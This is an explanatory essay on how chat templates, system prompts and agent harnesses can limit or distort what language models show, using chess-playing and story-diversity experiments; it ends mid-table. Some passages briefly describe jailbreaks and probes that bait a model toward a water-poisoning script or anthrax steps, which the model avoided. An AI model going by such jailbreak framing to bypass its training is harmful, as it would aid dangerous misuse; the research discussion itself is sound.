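# Whether chat and agent wrappers limit or distort what language models can do

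## What a wrapper is and how it could limit or distort a model

A large language model is a program that estimates what is likely to come next in any stretch of text. ChatGPT and Claude each contain such a model, but the companies behind them add layers between it and the user. They first train the model further so that it answers as an assistant, then put every conversation into a fixed format and place their own instructions in front of it. Increasingly, they also connect the model to a program that can run commands or searches. A wrapper is any of these layers. Wrappers matter when judging what a model can do because every test uses one, and a poor result may be due to either the wrapper or the model.

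### From predicting text to acting on it

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the single steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token and the bar means "given". To make the model write, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the result. The later layers don't change this loop, so even in an elaborate product the model receives a string of tokens and returns probabilities for the next one.

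Developers first train a model on this task alone, usually with 5 to 50 trillion tokens of text or more, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026). The result is a base model. Predicting text well takes more than grammar. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 correctly, for example, a model needs some procedure for multiplying long numbers, according to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026).

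A base model responds to a request according to the sort of document the request resembles. Given the first half of a document, it generates a plausible second half, and O'Reilly's *Moving Toward Chat*, a chapter from a textbook on prompting, warns that it can mimic the dark side of the internet as well as the light. Lambert compares two models' responses to the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Both named George W. Bush. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which researchers made from that base model by further training, gave the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped.

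A base model can serve as a rough assistant if the text before the question makes a helpful answer likely. Mayne, who says he was the first person employed as a prompt engineer, recalls in *Base Models vs Post-Training* that "Pretend you're a chatbot" was enough. Marks and colleagues describe a more reliable method from 2021, in which researchers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. Plain text that the model continues in this way is called a completion prompt. Writing good ones took skill, and companies wanted a product that worked without them.

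Post-training removes most of that need by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers show the model sample answers and train it to reproduce them. Then they often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training pushes the language model toward answers with a high predicted score. In Lambert's notation the aim is to make

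E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

as large as possible, where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π_ref is the model as it stood before this stage, D measures how far the two have drifted apart, and β sets the price of drifting. For mathematics and code, developers can replace human preference by a check: is the final answer right, do the tests pass? A base model after post-training for conversation is a chat model.

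The remaining layers leave the weights alone.

| Layer | What it does | Changes the weights? | Who usually sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Turns a base model into a chat model | Yes | The model's developer |
| Chat template | Marks where each speaker's text begins and ends | No | The model's developer |
| System prompt | Puts standing instructions before the user's messages | No | The operator of the product |
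| Harness | Runs tools, manages the context, decides when to stop | No | The developer, another company or the user |
| Filters around the model | Block or redirect some requests and answers | No | The developer or the operator |

The harness, which many writers call a scaffold, has the most varied duties. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides them into six. A harness controls what the model sees of its surroundings, assembles the context for each step, runs the loop of steps, carries out actions, stores files and progress, and checks results or recovers from errors. A chat window with no tools does little of this beyond keeping the conversation so far.

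### One request in three forms

Suppose someone wants to know how many words the file report.txt contains.

The request might be written as the completion prompt "The file report.txt contains exactly". The model continues with what tends to come next in such documents, a number and the word "words". The number is a guess because the prompt doesn't include the file's contents.

A chat template turns the request into one unbroken string. The string starts with a marker that opens the system turn, followed by the operator's instructions, perhaps "You are a helpful assistant", and a marker that closes the turn. The user's turn follows in the same form, with the sentence "How many words does report.txt contain?" between its opening and closing markers. The string ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there as it would continue any other text. When it produces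 a closing marker, the program around it stops the generation and shows the user the text between the two markers. The markers differ from company to company; in the format that Marks and colleagues show for Claude, the two speakers are labeled "Human" and "Assistant". Because post-training used the same markers repeatedly, they are a very strong cue to answer as the assistant. A good chat model will probably reply that it cannot open the file and ask the user to paste the text.

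In an agent harness the same question takes one pass through a loop and a short second call:

1. The harness builds a string much like the one above and adds a description of the tools on offer, among them a command line.
2. The model continues the string with a tool call, a structured piece of text that names the command line and the command that counts the words in report.txt.
3. The harness recognises the tool call, halts the model, checks whether the user's settings allow the command, and runs it.
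4. The command returns 4,182. The harness adds this result to the string, between markers of its own.
5. The harness runs the model again on the longer string. The most likely continuation is now a sentence with the right number in it, and since that sentence contains no further tool call, the loop ends.

On a longer job, the loop may run hundreds of times, and the string can outgrow the context window, which is the amount of text the model can process at once. The harness then has to drop some of the text or replace the older history with a summary (compaction). The harness also determines whether the private reasoning from earlier steps stays in the string (retained reasoning) or is removed.

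The same chat model could have produced all three outcomes: an invented number, a statement that it cannot see the file, and the correct count. A grader who gives one point for the correct count would score them 0, 0 and 1.

### Limiting and distorting

People who complain about wrappers usually mean one of two things. Both can be defined using S(m, w), the score of model m in wrapper w on some fixed set of tasks.

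A wrapper w *limits* m if some other wrapper w′ gives the same weights a higher score with comparable resources, that is, if S(m, w′) > S(m, w). Resources include money, time, length of reasoning and number of attempts. A wrapper that lets a model try each problem a hundred times and keeps the best attempt will nearly always score higher, but that doesn't show that a single attempt hides the model's true ability. Tools are harder to classify. In the report.txt example, the command line did the counting, so one could argue that the harness added an ability rather than releasing one the model already had. But the model still relied on its weights to produce the right command and interpret the output. It is probably reasonable to decide based on the task. A wrapper without a command line limits the model if a person doing the same job would have one, but not if the test is meant to measure mental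 counting.

Under this definition, one better wrapper w′ is enough to prove that w limits the model, but a long search that fails shows only that nobody has found a better wrapper yet. Every published score is therefore a lower bound on what the weights could do. The search for prompts, tools and settings that bring out an ability is called elicitation. Because a slightly better wrapper very likely exists for every model, showing that a wrapper limits a model matters less than how large the gap is and whether it exceeds the variation between repeated runs.

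A wrapper *distorts* if it changes the range or character of what a model produces, or if it reverses the ranking of two models. The first kind of distortion can occur without changing the average score. For example, a chat format might leave the quality of a model's stories unchanged but make them all resemble one another. The following invented scores illustrate a reversal.

| | Chat window, no tools | Agent harness |
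|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62 | 70 |
| Model B | 55 | 81 |

Model A leads Model B by 7 points in the chat window but trails by 11 in the harness. Both models score higher in the harness, A by 8 points and B by 26. If a wrapper raised or lowered every model's score by the same amount, the score S(m, w) would be a sum a(m) + h(w) of one term for the model and one for the wrapper. A's lead over B would then be a(A) − a(B) in every column and could never change sign. A reversal therefore means that the wrapper suits some models better than others, but we can't infer from it which column is distorted. A buyer who wants a model for programming should use the harness column, while the chat column is probably the better guide for a buyer who wants a model for conversation.

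### Comparisons that people run together

Post-training makes the definitions awkward, because it changes the weights. A base model and the chat model made from it are two different values of m, and "the same weights in another wrapper" cannot mean both of them. Many disputes about wrappers go wrong at this point. Four more invented scores show how much depends on the choice of comparison:

| | Chat template | Completion prompt |
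|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30 | 65 |
| Chat model | 60 | 40 |

**Same weights, different formats.** In the lower row, the chat model loses 20 points without its template. This kind of comparison can prove that a format limits or distorts a model, because only the format changes. For example, Marks and colleagues typed "Please write me a poem about cats" into Claude Opus 4.6 with no chat formatting. The model continued with the closing lines of a Jupyter notebook, a type of file that mixes code and notes, as though the request had been a field in that file. The weights can surely produce a poem about cats, so the format explains why they didn't. Such a comparison cannot show what post-training did, because both runs use the post-trained model.

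One method compares the base weights and the chat weights on the same text. In the left column, post-training seems to have added 30 points, and in the right column it seems to have removed 25. Each result is true of one format. The method can prove that post-training changed the model, and Marks and colleagues use it well for that purpose. They wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless puzzle about dice and a script for poisoning a city's water, and cut it off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with the outcome that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and with the other outcome 1% of the time. This preference held across 50 variants of the text, while the base model typically gave each side of the coin about half. The method is a weak measure of lost or gained ability, though, because the shared text may suit one model and handicap the other.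 For example, a strict grader of Lambert's sentence about the president could mark the base model down for running on, even though it had supplied the name.

**Each model in its own best format.** This compares the highest S(b, w) with the highest S(c, w) over all wrappers w, where b is the base model and c is the chat model. The base model's best score is 65 and the chat model's is 60, so by this comparison post-training lowered the best score by 5 points. This comes closest to what people mean when they ask which weights can do more, and it is what matters to a user who can choose any wrapper. It doesn't show which layer made the difference, and it depends on how well each model's best wrapper was searched for. A team that spends six months on prompts for the chat model and an afternoon on the base model will overstate the benefit of chat training.

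A chat model without its template is neither the assistant nor the base model, and results from it should not be treated as results from either. People often treat it as the base model, and Mayne comes close to this when he explains jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, as a way to "speak to the model below". The poem about cats seems to support him, and Marks and colleagues find that completions outside a dialogue look very much like a base model's. But post-training still affected their coin flip, which took place in the user's turn, where the assistant was not supposed to be speaking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changed the subject every time they gave it the start of a numbered list of steps for making anthrax, with no dialogue around it.

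### Where the missing ability might be

Among people who agree that a chat window can show less than a model's weights contain, there are quite different views of why.

On one view, the assistant is a character, and the model could have produced others. The view takes its name from *Simulators*, an essay the pseudonymous writer Janus published in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Scott Alexander summarises it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Writers on AI safety had until then sorted imagined systems into agents that pursue a goal unaided, genies that carry out an order and wait for the next, and oracles that answer questions. Janus argued that models like GPT are instead closer to a rule for how a text continues, somewhat as physics is a rule for how matter moves. The people in the text may have aims, expertise and blind spots, and the model will continue a fool's text as readily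 as an expert's. On this view, a test in the chat format measures the assistant, and a different character might have done better.

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, give the idea its most developed form. In their persona selection model, a base model learns to produce many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them. In a shorter account for general readers, Anthropic adds that human-like behaviour appears to be the default and that the company would not know how to train an assistant that lacked it. As part of their evidence, Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu and others, who found a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how assistant-like its behaviour is. Lu and others found the same direction in versions from before post-training, which would be hard to explain if post-training had built the assistant from nothing.

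It is less clear how much this implies about hidden ability. Under the persona account, some failures could remain whatever character the model played. For example, Marks and colleagues attribute an assistant's claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 to the limits of the underlying model. Post-training may also do more than select from what the base model can already do. Lambert thinks that base models set the upper limit and that post-training has mostly helped models reach it, but he leaves open whether large-scale reinforcement learning teaches new abilities. Marks and colleagues point to small models that seem to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during later training. They expect the view that post-training only elicits existing abilities to become less accurate as developers put more computing power into post-training. If post-training creates more new abilities, there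 will be less to recover by going back to the base model.

A second view is that models are limited by missing equipment. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, an essay forecasting AI progress to the end of 2027, attributes the advance from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to more computing power, better algorithms and what he calls "unhobbling". He argues that models learn impressive raw abilities but are "hobbled in all sorts of dumb ways", and that fairly simple changes can unlock those abilities. He expected such changes to turn chatbots into agents that could stand in for a remote worker. He is only partly a critic of chat. His remedies include step-by-step reasoning, tools and scaffolding, but his list begins with RLHF, the training that made chat models. He thinks a chat window with nothing attached to it limits models, but that post-training helped unlock their abilities.

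In terms of S(m, w), unhobbling is the testable claim that, for most models, the best available score is far above the score in plain chat. Aschenbrenner's word for the abilities that these changes unlock, "latent", is less precise, because any gain from a tool can be mistaken for an ability the model already had. The command line that counted the words in report.txt gave the model access to a file, and no ability in the weights could have replaced that access. To show that a harness released an existing ability, one would use a harness that supplies as little as possible besides the chance to act, and measure how much of the gain remains.

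Guo and colleagues define an agent as a pair ⟨M, H⟩ of model and harness. They argue that performance belongs to the pair, and they reject attempts to isolate the model's share. A model does not by itself determine what it can observe, which actions it may take, where its progress is stored or how its mistakes are noticed, so a score for the model alone leaves out the harness's contribution. On this view, S(m, w) is the basic quantity, and "the ability of m" is at best a summary of it. This view fits the invented reversal of models A and B better than the other two views do, since neither an assistant's character nor a lack of tools explains on its own why one model should gain three times as much as another from the same harness.

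If wrappers mostly shift every model's performance by about the same amount, then a(m) is an adequate measure, one ranking will serve all purposes, and there is no need to discuss pairs. How seriously to take any ranking of models therefore depends on how common reversals are, which is an empirical question. One recent development, though, supports Guo and colleagues. Developers increasingly train planning, tool use and error recovery into the weights by having the model practise in interactive environments. A model that has practised with one set of tools may do worse with another, so even a plain harness that treats all models alike may give some of them an advantage.

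## Chess played as text to continue and as a conversation

Chess makes a good first test of these definitions because a program can check whether a move is legal and how strong it is, and because people write games down as text that a language model can continue. In the usual notation, 1. e4 e5 means White began by moving a pawn to e4 and Black answered by moving a pawn to e5. Capital letters stand for the other pieces, so Nf6 means a knight moves to f6. A user can give a model such a record to continue, or ask it for a move in conversation. In 2023, OpenAI's models played very differently depending on which approach was used.

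### A completion model that could play

OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on 18 September 2023. It took completion prompts, unlike the chat models behind ChatGPT. Slatton (2023) had earlier tried to build a chess program on the chat model GPT-4, using long instructions, descriptions of the board and step-by-step reasoning, but the program lost badly to an engine that looked one move ahead. He gave the new model a game record in the style of a grandmaster's game and let it continue. It readily beat level 4 of Stockfish, a strong chess engine with adjustable levels, and lost respectably to level 5. He estimated the ratings of those levels at 1700 and 2000, and the model's at about 1800.

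These are Elo ratings, which turn results into numbers. A player rated R has an expected score against an opponent rated Rₒ of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rₒ − R)/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. A lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 0.76, and a lead of 400 points about 0.91. Only differences enter the formula, so a rating means little without the pool of opponents it came from.

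Other people soon got similar results. A programmer whose figures appeared alongside Slatton's posts ran 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and found that 99.7% of the model's 8,000 moves were legal. *Debunking the Chessboard* (Acher, 2023) ran hundreds of games with different models and prompts and estimated a rating of about 1750. A commenter in *Could illegal moves be explicitly prohibited in the prompt*, a LessWrong forum discussion, thought the model might reach 2000 against straightforward play but called its strength very uneven overall.

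Slatton concluded that RLHF caused the chat models' weaker chess. His comparison can't establish that, because GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct have different weights as well as different input formats. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct also isn't a base model, since OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, so at least some kinds of post-training leave good chess intact.

### Predicting a game and trying to win it

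Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, gave the completion model game records with a header that named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players. He connected it to Lichess, a free chess site, so that anyone could play against it. The model made no illegal moves in at least a few thousand moves, and it beat Carlini, a casual player. GPT-4 couldn't get through a whole game against him without making a few illegal moves.

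He argues that the model was continuing a plausible game record rather than trying to win. When he began a game with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings the king out on the second move, the model brought out Black's king too. This is a terrible reply, but people tend to play it in joke games.

Carlini then tested the idea on puzzles, which ask for the winning moves in a position from a real game. He gave the model each position after either the moves from the real game or a legal but absurd series of moves that led to the same position. The model did half as well after the absurd moves. Carlini suggests that these moves may have made the record look like a game between weak players, which the model then continued with weak moves, or that they may have made the model lose track of where the pieces were. His test can't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that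 the text leading up to a position can halve a model's score even without a chat template.

Even a missing space could change a move. One opponent castled on the king's side, written O-O, and Carlini's program sent the model the game record without a space at the end. The model continued with "-O", which made the opponent's move O-O-O, castling on the queen's side.

### Getting a chat model to play

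In November 2024 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight had thirteen models play chess against Stockfish on its lowest difficulty setting. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) says the models ranged from a small Llama model to GPT-3.5. Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did well. A LessWrong post about the test, *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*, lists the four explanations Dynomight considered, none of which involved the wording or layout of the request: instruction tuning destroys an ability that large base models have, OpenAI trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on more chess games, some model architectures suit chess better, or different kinds of training data compete with one another.

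Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, summarises follow-up experiments in which Dynomight tried many chess prompts on GPT-4o, a chat model. The two changes that helped most were including three examples of an input with a valid move as the answer, and having the model repeat all the moves so far before adding its own, which Dynomight called regurgitation. With these changes, GPT-4o played almost as well as the completion model.

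This compares one set of weights in two wrappers, so it shows that the original prompt limited GPT-4o. It is also evidence against the idea that post-training had destroyed GPT-4o's chess. GPT-4o stayed inside its chat template throughout, so the template alone can't have held it back. Regurgitation probably works because, once the model has copied out the moves, its own answer contains a game record to continue. This adds little text, since copying out a 40-move game takes perhaps a few hundred tokens. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* reported that a similar trick worked in 2023, when supplying the whole game at every turn produced play at a rating of around 1000 from a model then famous for illegal moves.

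### One block of moves against alternating turns

A more controlled experiment had appeared in June 2024. *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024) came out of a training program for AI safety researchers. It used three kinds of input, shown here for one position:

| | Completion prompt | Chat, one block | Chat, alternating turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the moves | A header for a world championship game between Carlsen and Nepomniachtchi, with their ratings and a win for the model's side | A system prompt that makes the model a chess tutor and asks for a move without commentary | A system prompt that asks the model to play chess against the user |
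| The moves | 1. e4 e5 2. Qh5 Nc6 3. Bc4 | 1. e4 e5 2. Qh5 Nc6 3. Bc4, all in one user turn | e4, Qh5 and Bc4 in three user turns, with e5 and Nc6 in two assistant turns between them |
| What the model writes | The next move in the record | An assistant turn with Black's move | An assistant turn with Black's move |

White threatens checkmate on f7, and Black can stop it with g6. A human who can find that move in one column can find it in all three.

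The researchers gave the completion prompt to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and the two chat formats to gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model. They stopped recorded games, most of them played by people on Lichess, at random points and asked for the next move. They measured how often a move was illegal and its "regret", which is how much worse Stockfish rated the resulting position than the position after Stockfish's own move.

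Before any further training, the chat model's rate of illegal moves ranged from roughly 5% with the best prompt to a little over 25% with the worst prompt that still almost always produced something in the form of a chess move. The completion model's rate was about 0.25% as Black and 0.1% as White. Presenting the game as alternating turns led to more illegal moves and weaker play than presenting it as one block, though at this stage the difference seemed to be one of degree.

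They then trained separate copies of gpt-3.5-turbo, one for each prompt, to choose good moves. They used best-of-N fine-tuning, in which a model usually generates several answers and trains on the best of them. After training, the copies' illegal-move rates formed two clusters, whereas the copies should have played alike if the chat model had merely needed practice with an unfamiliar layout. The copies trained on one block of moves did better than those trained on alternating turns, and mostly chose the same moves as one another, whatever the wording of the prompt. The alternating-turn copies agreed with the trained one-block copies less often than untrained gpt-3.5-turbo did when it saw the game in one block.

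This experiment isolates the effect of format much better than a comparison of GPT-4 with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct does. Those two models differ in their weights and in what OpenAI did to them after pretraining, and either difference could explain a gap in their chess performance. In the experiment, every copy began with the same weights and saw the same games. The main difference between the groups was whether line breaks and speaker labels separated the moves.

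The experiment has weaknesses, and the post's current title fits the evidence better than its broader original, *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*. One commenter objected that the researchers had perhaps not trained enough. He said that OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably adjusts only a small set of added weights, and that training the whole model might have closed the gap. Another commenter pointed out that results can vary a lot between training runs. Also, if the copies learned from their own best attempts, a layout that produced poor attempts also produced poor training examples, which would account for some of the lasting gap.

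The experiment also does not explain the whole gap between the chat model and the completion model, because none of the trained copies made legal moves as reliably as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The researchers concluded that either the chat format or the chat training was holding the chat model back, but they could not tell which.

### Other explanations

In a December 2023 paper that Willison quotes, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's pretraining data included records of chess games, all between players rated 1800 or higher. This could explain why OpenAI's models had a talent for chess that Willison, writing in November 2024, had not seen in other companies' models. It might also explain a rating near 1800 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, if that model was trained on a similar collection, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed. But the data can't be the full explanation, since GPT-4 was trained on those games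 and still played badly in conversation. GPT-4o's improvement is even harder to explain this way, because changing a prompt adds nothing to the training data.

How well a model plays chess probably depends on both its training data and the format of the prompt. A model that has seen millions of moves in one notation may learn to play only when the text looks like that notation. The first commenter on the fine-tuning experiment suggested this, and thought that so much training on one notation might even make GPT-3.5 worse in other layouts. On this account, a model gains the ability from its training data but shows it only when the request is in a suitable format.

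*Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight* cites an analysis by Adam Karvonen in which many of GPT-4's losses to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct came from illegal moves. Over a whole game, a small difference in the rate of illegal moves can greatly change the results. Suppose a model has to make 40 moves, any illegal move loses the game, and the chance of an illegal move is independent from move to move. If 5% of its moves are illegal, it finishes without a forfeit 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13% of the time. At 0.25%, it finishes 0.9975⁴⁰ ≈ 90% of the time. Two models of equal strategic skill could therefore look like a beginner and a strong amateur.

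The regret scores in the fine-tuning experiment support this to some extent. With the best prompts, the researchers found no clear difference in quality between the chat model's legal moves and the completion model's. However, they compared models only in positions where every model in the group had made a legal move, which left out many of the hardest positions. So the chat format more clearly reduced the model's ability to play legal moves than its ability to choose good ones, but it may have reduced both.

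Some of the effects that people attributed to chat came from particular sentences in the prompt. In the one-block format, gpt-3.5-turbo made legal moves much more often when the task was repeated at the end of the user's message, and less often when sample outputs were added. Examples had helped in Dynomight's experiments, but those examples showed GPT-4o whole inputs with their answers. The fine-tuning researchers listed only three moves with no positions attached, and one was written incorrectly (aRxd3# instead of Raxd3#). The effects of wording largely disappeared once the researchers had trained the model on each prompt, but the difference between one block and alternating turns remained, which is the best reason to treat layout as a separate cause.

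Dynomight found a much smaller gap between base and chat versions of models from other companies. If chat training generally destroyed chess ability, a large gap should have appeared there too. A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that Dynomight had given the base models an instruction instead of a plain game record to continue, which may have understated their ability. A simpler explanation may be that those base models had seen few chess games and would have played badly in any format, leaving little ability for a wrapper to hide. The result is therefore weak evidence against a format effect in OpenAI's models, though it does show that the effect needn't extend to every model.

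### Newer models and newer ratings

Models that reason privately before they answer depend less on a familiar game record. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Chess*, had more than 50 models play Black against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. Each move started a new conversation without the earlier moves. The model could ask for a diagram of the board or a list of legal moves, or make a move. Models specially trained to reason won 45.4% of their games on average. The others won 0.7%, and 71.9% of their games ended in errors such as repeated invalid actions.

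Kolasani and colleagues then changed parts of the set-up for two reasoning models, both at a low reasoning setting. The scores below count a draw as half a win, so a model with as many wins as losses scores 50.

| Change to the standard set-up | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Board and legal moves in the prompt, moving the only action | 71.7 | 96.7 |
| Position as a one-line code instead of a diagram | 63.3 | 95.0 |
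| No list of legal moves | 36.7 | 86.7 |
| Earlier moves added | 75.0 | 76.7 |

Each score is based on 30 games and has a standard error of up to 9 points, so Grok 3 Mini's 10-point gain in the second row could easily be chance, though o4-mini's 23-point gain probably isn't. O4-mini's gain came from removing steps from the harness, so that the model received the same information without having to request it.

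O4-mini leads in every row of the table, but its lead ranges from under 2 points to 50, which suggests that the changes affected the two models differently. Grok 3 Mini scored 25 points lower without the list of legal moves, while o4-mini scored higher, though that increase could be chance. Having the earlier moves made little difference to o4-mini, although gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct needed them to play well. A random opponent is a low standard, and every version of the test kept the conversation format, so none shows how these models would play from a bare game record.

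Against a real engine, the best model Kolasani and colleagues rated was o3 at a low reasoning setting, at 758. More recent figures come from ChessBench, a site that, according to jonathan (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, measures how well language models play. *ChessBench* (2026), a summary that Claude wrote and that the same blog published on 28 July, puts gemini-3.1-pro-preview first at 1149 and gpt-5.5 second at 1119. These numbers are not on one scale:

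| Rating | Model | Basis of the rating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1800 | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Estimated ratings of Stockfish levels | Slatton |
| About 1750 | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Games against chess engines at several strengths | Acher |
| 758 | o3 (low) | The Dragon engine, with levels matched to ratings on chess.com | Kolasani and colleagues |
| 1149 | gemini-3.1-pro-preview | ChessBench's own scale | *ChessBench* |

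The ratings of 1800 and 1149 are not directly comparable because the opponents and the inputs both changed, so the gap of about 650 points does not show that language models have become worse at chess since 2023. Kolasani and colleagues describe 758 on chess.com's scale as slightly above the average player. These ratings illustrate the complaint by Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025), in *ChessQA*, that chess tests of language models are ad hoc and narrow, which makes it hard to tell how post-training affects a model's understanding of the game.

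The ChessBench summary also claims that current models play badly because they lack an adequate internal model of the board. Its main evidence is that giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. But finding the legal moves is part of playing chess, and the list did that part for the model. Even with the list, 27% of its moves were illegal, and a failure to work out which moves are legal can't explain those, because the legal moves were in the prompt. The ratings don't fit the claim neatly either. ChessBench scores a model's legality by multiplying its share of legal moves by its share of games without an illegal move. gpt-5.4 has the highest legality score, 0.915, but gemini-3.1-pro-preview, which scores 0.810, has a rating 120 points higher.

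## Open-ended writing with and without the chat template

A request for a story has many good answers, whereas a chess position often has one best move. A wrapper can therefore distort a model's writing by making its stories more alike.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real requests that allow many good answers. They found that individual models tend to repeat themselves and that, to an even greater degree, different models give strikingly similar answers. The public broadcaster KQED reported that when Jiang asked American and Chinese models for a metaphor for time, they overwhelmingly chose a river, though a few chose a weaver. Jiang also raised the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely to be picked, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet still kept naming the hero of its 50-word toad stories Ziggy or Pip.

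These models were all trained for chat and answered in the chat format, so the results don't show whether the training or the format narrowed the answers.

### Measuring variety

One common measure of variety is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers on theme i. Suppose a model writes 50 metaphors about time, of which 40 are about rivers and 10 are about weavers. Then H = −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.50. If another model spreads its 50 metaphors evenly over ten themes, H = ln 10 ≈ 2.30. The quantity e^H is easier to interpret because it is the number of equally common themes that would have the same entropy. It is about 1.65 for the first model and 10 for the second.

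To use entropy, someone has to sort the answers into themes. Researchers often avoid this by turning each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then average 1 − cos(a, b) over all pairs of answers, where cos(a, b) is 1 if the two embeddings point the same way. The Vendi Score is closer to entropy, since it also computes e^H, but from the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between N answers, divided by N, instead of from theme shares. If answers on the same theme had a similarity of 1 and answers on different themes had a similarity of 0, the Vendi Score would also be 1.65 and 10 in the example.

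### Taking the template away

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five small chat models the same requests inside the full chat template and as bare text. The nine tasks included answering everyday questions, finishing stories and recommending books. The bare requests produced more varied answers in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. The table shows the average embedding distance between ten answers to the same prompt for two of the story tasks. WritingPrompts is a collection of story premises from Reddit, and ROCStory is a collection of very short stories.

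| Model | WritingPrompts, template | WritingPrompts, bare | ROCStory, template | ROCStory, bare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Removing the template raised the scores by 18% to 37% on WritingPrompts and by 42% to 122% on ROCStory. It made less difference when the models had to write a sentence from a few given words, such as "hay", "eat" and "horse", probably because that task leaves less room for variety.

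The entropy scores for news, travel and books are harder to trust. Yun and colleagues say they divided each entropy by its largest possible value, so no score should exceed 1, but some are above 4. One of their examples still clearly shows the direction of the effect. When they asked for a random news item 1,024 times, the items were overwhelmingly about science with the template but ranged over sports, health and politics without it.

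Yun and colleagues also altered the template in stages on three models. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones in the same layout did little to make answers more varied. Plain "user:" and "assistant:" labels helped somewhat more, but the bare request gave the most varied answers. The models therefore seem to respond to the layout of a conversation, not only to the exact markers from their training. The stages don't fully isolate the layout, though, because Qwen's template includes a system prompt that calls it a helpful assistant, and this disappears along with the markers.

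In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) repeated Jiang's metaphor test with fourteen models. Each model wrote 50 metaphors about time with the chat template and 50 without it. With the template, the answers mostly fell into the two familiar groups, rivers and weavers, but without it the models also described time as a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. Some of the similarity between different companies' models may therefore depend on the chat format. Kwon and Zou show the change in a plot of embeddings but don't calculate a diversity score, so the size of the effect is unclear.

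### Separating training from format

Both experiments used only chat models. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) compared five small open base models with their chat versions on 53 story premises from Reddit. The prompts also included the first 20 tokens of a human-written story, because without this opening the base models often repeated themselves or wrote something other than a story. Each model wrote 50 stories per premise, each from a different opening.

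| | Completion prompt | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Most varied | Not tested |
| Chat model | Less varied | Least varied |

This order held for all five pairs on the Vendi Score and a related measure, except in one comparison of the two prompts for Llama 3.1 8B based only on wording. The difference between the rows comes from training, because the prompt stays the same, while the difference within the lower row comes from format, though the prompt's wording also changes slightly, from "The story is as follows" to "Write a story".

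Testing a base model with the chat template would have been useful. If the template narrows a model's stories only because training has made it a cue, it should have little effect on a base model that never learned to use it.

Peeperkorn and colleagues also followed two of the models through the stages of post-training. Variety fell when developers trained the models on sample answers, and fell more sharply with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers had little effect.

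*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test of the variety of poems from a 70-billion-parameter model. The model's diversity score was 45.4% before post-training, 20.8% after training on sample answers and 10.8% after DPO. Each stage roughly halved the score, so training on sample answers may reduce variety more than Peeperkorn and colleagues' results suggest.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traces the loss of diversity in the Olmo 3 models to their weights rather than their output format. The format here is chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the finding doesn't rule out an effect of chat templates.

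Another experiment by Yun and colleagues complicates their own account. They fine-tuned copies of a small Llama model on sample answers, some with the template and some without it. These are the diversity scores on the three story tasks:

| Format in training | Format in the test | WritingPrompts | ROCStory | Story Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Template | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
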